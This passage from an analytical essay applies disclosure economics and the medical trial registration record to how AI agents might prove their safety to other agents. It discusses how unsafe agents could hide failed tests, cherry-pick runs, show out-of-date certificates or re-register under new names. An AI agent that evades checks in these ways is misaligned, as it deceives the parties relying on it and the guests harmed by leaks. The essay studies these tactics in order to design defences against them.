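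Models' training data probably covers unraveling, so they might give the textbook answer when they recognise the game. Some rounds should therefore disguise it, for example as a hotel choosing a booking agent, and make some grades more common than others. It is also important to pair different models, because two copies of one model may reason alike and reach the equilibrium more easily. If guesses about an undisclosed grade vary by about one grade, 400 of them would give the average to within 0.1 grades. The guesses should come from many differently worded prompts, since a model tends to repeat its answer when given the same prompt.

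A follow-up experiment could let the sender explain its silence in one sentence. In equilibrium, the explanation should not change the receiver's guess, because every silent sender would choose the most convincing excuse. Any rise in the guess would measure how much an agent can gain from a good excuse.

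## Which rules stop unsafe agents from hiding behind silence?

An agent can excuse its silence only while the receiver cannot tell whether it has evidence. A public registry of which agents took a test can remove that doubt, even if the results stay private. In the earlier example, where half of all agents have a certificate, the receiver rates every silent agent at 0.41 without a registry. With one, an agent that never took the test gets the average rating, 0.5. If an agent took the test but shows nothing, full unraveling pushes its rating towards zero.

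A registry that lists every run also exposes cherry-picking. A receiver that sees ten runs can ask for eight passes instead of three, which few unsafe agents can show. But the registry has to link runs to the operator as well as the agent, because otherwise an agent that fails can return under a new name. If receivers ask for three passes in three runs, an unsafe agent that passes each run half the time needs eight names on average, which is no obstacle if names are easy to get.

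Developers can also test in private first and register a test only when they expect to pass. The public log in Attestable Audits has this gap because it contains only the audits that owners chose to run there. A registry also discourages testing, much as a duty to publish does.

### What happened when medicine registered its trials

Drug companies seeking approval in the United States must report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so researchers can compare what the regulator saw with what doctors could read in journals. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, made this comparison for four newer antidepressants and compared the results with Turner's 2008 study of 12 older ones. A 2005 requirement to register trials and a 2007 American law on reporting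 their results came between the two groups of approvals.

| | Older drugs, approved 1987 to 2002 | Newer drugs, approved 2008 to 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Trials the FDA judged positive | 38 | 15 |
| Other trials that journals reported in line with the FDA | 11% | 47% |
| Overstatement of the drugs' effect in journals, in standard deviations | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Companies published 37 of the 38 positive older trials, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that 23 older trials had unpublished results, so 22 of the 36 less favourable trials went unpublished. Reporting clearly improved after that, but the newer drugs still looked about a fifth more effective in journals than in the FDA's data.

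Registration may not fully explain the improvement. The newer trials were about three times as large, and large trials are harder to leave unpublished. The newer drugs' 15 negative trials do suggest that registration helped. All eight with a registry number appeared in journals, although two appeared with a more favourable result than the FDA had found, while six of the seven without a number were never published. However, the unnumbered trials may be older, and five of the six unpublished ones tested the same drug.

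*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reports a much sharper change in large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

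Registration requires researchers to name their main outcome in advance, so they cannot pick the most favorable one afterwards. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, the later trials might have looked almost as successful as the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations for the drop. Tougher comparisons do not explain it, because later trials used a placebo at least as often as earlier ones (64% versus 60%). Nor does a loss of industry support, since 23 of the 25 later trials had such support. Unpublished failures are also an unlikely cause, because nearly all trials of this size are published.

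It is harder to rule out that the later treatments were less promising, since approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998. The sample also switches from unregistered to registered trials at a single date, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Of the 25 later trials, 18 received their first funding before 2000, so many were probably under way before they registered. Registration very likely caused part of the fall from 57% to 8%, but the size of the fall does not measure its effect.

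The heart trials suggest that a registry for AI agents should record each test's measure and pass mark before the test starts. If the registry only listed the tests, a developer could still report whichever sub-score came out well.

### Results that go out of date

An agent can also hide a bad test result by showing an older good one. Suppose each monthly update has a 5% chance of making a safe agent unsafe, and later updates do not repair it. An agent that was safe when it passed its test has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of still being safe a year later. If certificates expire after three months, that chance is still about 86% when they expire. An agent that then shows no new certificate is silent about its current safety, and the receiver can treat that silence with suspicion. But operators have to pay for four tests a year instead of one, which burdens small operators most.

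Expiry is too slow if an agent leaks guest records the week after its test. The issuer can publish a list of revoked credentials for the receiver to check before relying on a credential. The sender cannot hide a revocation because it does not control the list. But the issuer has to learn of the leak, and it may be reluctant to revoke the credential if the sender pays it. The list also omits tests that the agent failed, since those never produced a credential.

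### Fixed lists and refusal

The receiver can stop the sender from choosing its own evidence by naming the test, the version, the number of runs and the pass mark. The sender then can't pick an easy test or prove only that it scored "at least 0.2". This does not always give the receiver more information, because the best of three results on a hard test can be more informative than one result named in advance. Developers will also train their agents for any test on a well-known list, which auditors can counter by keeping the questions secret and replacing them often. A list shared by many receivers is more practical than separate lists, because agents would have to take many more tests if each receiver wrote its own.

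A list of required evidence has little effect unless the receiver refuses agents that show none of it. Refusing them means the receiver doesn't have to infer what an agent's silence means, which both people and language models seem to do badly. But it also shuts out safe agents whose operators are too poor or too new to have them tested.

Suppose the hotel's agent accepts any agent whose expected score is at least 0.35, and gains the score minus 0.35 from each one it accepts. Scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and half of all agents have been tested. Tested agents that score below 0.35 stay silent, as do the untested agents. Together they average 0.42, so without a refusal rule the hotel's agent accepts every agent.

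| Rule | Agents tested | Hotel's average gain per agent it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Accept silent agents | 50% | 0.150 |
| Refuse silent agents | 50% | 0.106 |
| Refuse silent agents | 71% | 0.150 |
| Refuse silent agents | 100% | 0.211 |

If nobody responds to the refusal rule, it leaves the hotel worse off and turns away agents that are safe enough, about a third of all the agents the hotel meets. The hotel gains from the rule only if it raises the share of tested agents above 71%. Cheap or subsidised tests would help, and so would small trial jobs that involve no guest records and let new agents build a track record.

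### Checking one claim at random

Some receivers can verify a sender's claim themselves, but only have time to check one of the several properties it covers. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) works out the best rule for such a receiver when the sender wants to be accepted whatever the truth is.

Suppose an agent may or may not have each of three safeguards, all eight combinations are equally likely, and the hotel wants agents with at least two. The hotel asks the agent to name two safeguards it has, then tosses a coin to decide which one to check. An agent with two or three safeguards always passes. An agent with only one names that one and another it lacks, and passes half the time. The hotel makes the wrong decision in 19% of cases. The best rule without a coin toss accepts any agent that can show at least one of two particular safeguards, and is wrong in 25%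 of cases.

No rule can eliminate these mistakes. Take the simpler case of two safeguards, both of which the hotel requires, and write $m$ for the probability of a wrong decision about each kind of agent:

$$m(\text{both}) + m(\text{first only}) + m(\text{second only}) \ge 1$$

If the hotel refuses a fully safe agent after receiving its message, it makes a mistake. If it checks the first safeguard, an agent with only that safeguard could have sent the same message and passed. The same is true of the second. However the hotel mixes its responses, the probabilities of these three mistakes add up to at least one.

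Letting an agent choose which score to show can lead to fewer mistakes than checking one at random. If an agent has two scores and the hotel cares about their average, a random check is wrong a quarter of the time when the threshold is 0.5. If the agent chooses which score to show, and the hotel accepts the agent when that score is at least 2/3, the hotel is wrong only a sixth of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better in this example.

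Their receiver can punish the sender only by refusing. If a failed check also makes the sender forfeit a deposit worth $F$ times the contract, lying loses money on average once the chance that a check exposes the lie exceeds $1/(1+F)$. With a deposit of four times the contract's value, that threshold is one in five.

Burdea and colleagues found that one of the best rules in theory would also have earned receivers the most against the senders in their experiment. The actual receivers earned less because they checked and accepted too inconsistently. Ordinary software could apply such a rule more consistently than a person, and perhaps more consistently than a language model.

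### Does the receiver need to bind itself in advance?

Glazer and Rubinstein also found, for two properties, that the receiver has no reason to abandon the best rule once it has heard the sender's claim. This is surprising because being able to make binding promises usually helps. For example, the hotel might hope to get agents to admit bad results by promising some access to any agent that does.

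Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Evidence Games*, explain why such promises fail. In their example, a dean wants to pay each professor what that professor is worth. Half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average, a quarter can prove that they are worth 90, and a quarter have evidence that they are worth only 30. Without any promise, the last group hides its evidence, and the dean pays every silent professor the group average:

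$$\frac{0.5\times 60 + 0.25\times 30}{0.75} = 50$$

Professors with bad evidence will reveal it only if the dean pays them at least as much as they would get by staying silent. But the dean wants that evidence only to pay them less, so no promise improves on the original outcome.

Hart and colleagues prove that this holds generally under the following conditions:

- Each sender can show everything it has, or pass as a sender with less. If A can pass as B and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C.
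- Every sender wants the highest possible reward, whatever its evidence.
- Whatever the receiver believes, it has one ideal reward, and it does steadily worse the further it moves from that reward in either direction.
- Senders tell the whole truth when this costs them nothing, and there is always a tiny chance that a sender tells it anyway.

The last condition selects among equilibria. Without it, the receiver may be stuck in a worse equilibrium and could gain by committing to a better rule. Commitment can also help when the second condition fails. Suppose half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60, while the other half have bad evidence and are worth 30. Those with bad evidence want a salary close to 50, because a higher one brings unwelcome duties. Without commitment, everyone stays silent and gets 45, which is wrong by 15 for both kinds. If the dean commits to pay 30 for bad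 evidence and 70 for silence, professors with bad evidence reveal it and are paid correctly, and the others are overpaid by only 10. The dean has to commit in advance, because once silence proves that a professor is worth 60, the dean would no longer want to pay 70. An AI agent that prefers moderate access to full responsibility would be in a similar position to the professors with bad evidence.

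A hotel usually chooses among several booking agents. *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends the result to a receiver that allocates something among many senders, such as a single contract. The senders have independent private information and can present all their evidence at once. All versions of a given sender must rank the outcomes in the same order or in exactly the reverse order, and the receiver's payoff must be a weighted sum of the senders' payoffs, with weights that depend on their private information. Under these conditions, the receiver gains nothing from commitment or from randomising. Glazer and Rubinstein's receiver may need to randomise because their senders cannot present all their evidence.

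*The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) shows that the restriction on senders' preferences is essential. In one example, a receiver offers a sure middling reward for bad evidence and a gamble between the best and worst rewards for silence. Senders with bad evidence are willing to take the sure reward, so only good senders stay silent. The receiver would then want to give every silent sender the best reward, so the scheme works only if the receiver is bound to the gamble.

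People do not behave quite as the theorem assumes. Osun and Ozbay, in another paper called *Evidence Games*, tested a simple version in the laboratory and found that receivers did benefit from committing to their rewards in advance. They attribute this to an aversion to lying, which leads some senders to show bad evidence even when it lowers their reward, and which receivers can use to their advantage by committing. Whether language-model agents share this aversion probably depends on their training and instructions.

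This analysis takes the senders' evidence as given. In the refusal example, silent agents average exactly 0.35 when 71% of agents have been tested, so above that share the hotel would refuse them even without a commitment. Below it, the hotel has to turn away agents it would rather accept to keep its commitment. A binding public rule is therefore most useful at the start, while operators are still deciding whether testing is worth the cost.

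### Compulsion or market pressure

Compulsory disclosure removes the sender's choice. It has worked where buyers misread silence, as with hygiene cards and nutrition labels, but it can discourage testing, and nobody can enforce it without knowing which tests took place. Drug regulation deals with both problems by requiring companies to run trials before they can sell a drug and to hand over all of them to get approval. It also matters a great deal who receives the results. In the antidepressant studies, doctors who relied on journals saw a far more selective record than the regulator did.

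*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues for relying more on market pressure. Insurers can charge more for risky systems, buyers can write safety standards into their contracts, investors can examine risks before investing, and auditors can verify what companies claim. The paper gives an example from property insurance, where higher premiums led owners of commercial buildings to install new roofs. Market pressure also enforces itself, because a company that ignores it pays more or loses business.

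Tomei and colleagues do not think markets are enough by themselves. Many products run on the same few models, so one fault could cause losses across all of them at once, which is hard to insure. They also want companies to disclose risks in a standard form, because insurers and buyers need to compare risks in order to price them.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued for mandates in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure* on the grounds that only governments can compel companies to disclose, make the duty permanent and give it democratic legitimacy. Shavell's case for a duty on sellers was that voluntary disclosure leads to wasteful testing. The hotel example adds another argument, since guests bear much of the harm from a leak but take no part in the negotiation. A hotel that does not expect to pay for that harm will demand too little evidence. Market pressure seems most convincing where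 the receiver, or its insurer, bears the loss.

### The cost of making silence suspicious

Every remedy here makes it harder to stay silent, though people sometimes have good reasons to. Scott Peppet, a law professor, raised this objection in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). As verified information becomes easy to share, people with clean medical records or good credit scores will disclose them to get better terms. Everybody else must then disclose too or be assumed to have something bad to hide. Disclosure remains formally voluntary, but the consequences of refusing become too severe for it to be a real option.

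Even if an AI agent has no privacy of its own to lose, its operator and users do. Activity logs that prove careful behaviour may also contain customers' requests. Proofs that reveal only that the agent passed reduce what the receiver learns, but they do not remove the pressure to disclose, and may increase it by making disclosure less harmful to privacy.

Forbidding receivers from holding silence against an agent would help unsafe agents hide. In the five-grade example, if the hotel had to rate every silent agent at 3, unraveling would stop after the first round and grades 1 and 2 would pass as average. Hart and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the right to silence in criminal trials and conclude that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences from silence. But they model only the accuracy of the decision, and a right to silence also protects people from pressure.

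A narrower rule could limit what receivers may ask for. The hotel could demand a test result on resistance to malicious instructions and treat a missing result as a bad sign, but it would have no right to ask for activity logs or customer lists. Because the rule would apply to everyone, an agent that kept its logs private would no longer stand out.

### What one agent must show another today

As of late 2026, the common protocols do not require an agent to show another agent any safety evidence. Version 1.0 of Agent2Agent has no field for safety tests. An agent can ask callers to authenticate themselves, but this establishes their identity, not their safety. The specification also lets an agent mark a protocol extension as required. A group of receivers could use this to refuse callers that lack a particular credential, though the protocol itself would not require them to do so.

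No general law seems to impose such a duty either. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but that duty is owed to people, not to other agents, and doesn't cover test results. Hotels and booking companies can write evidence requirements into their own contracts.

Separate rules require developers to publish or share safety information. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. The hotel's agent could look up such a report, but the report would describe only the underlying model, and the operator could still say nothing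 about the finished agent.
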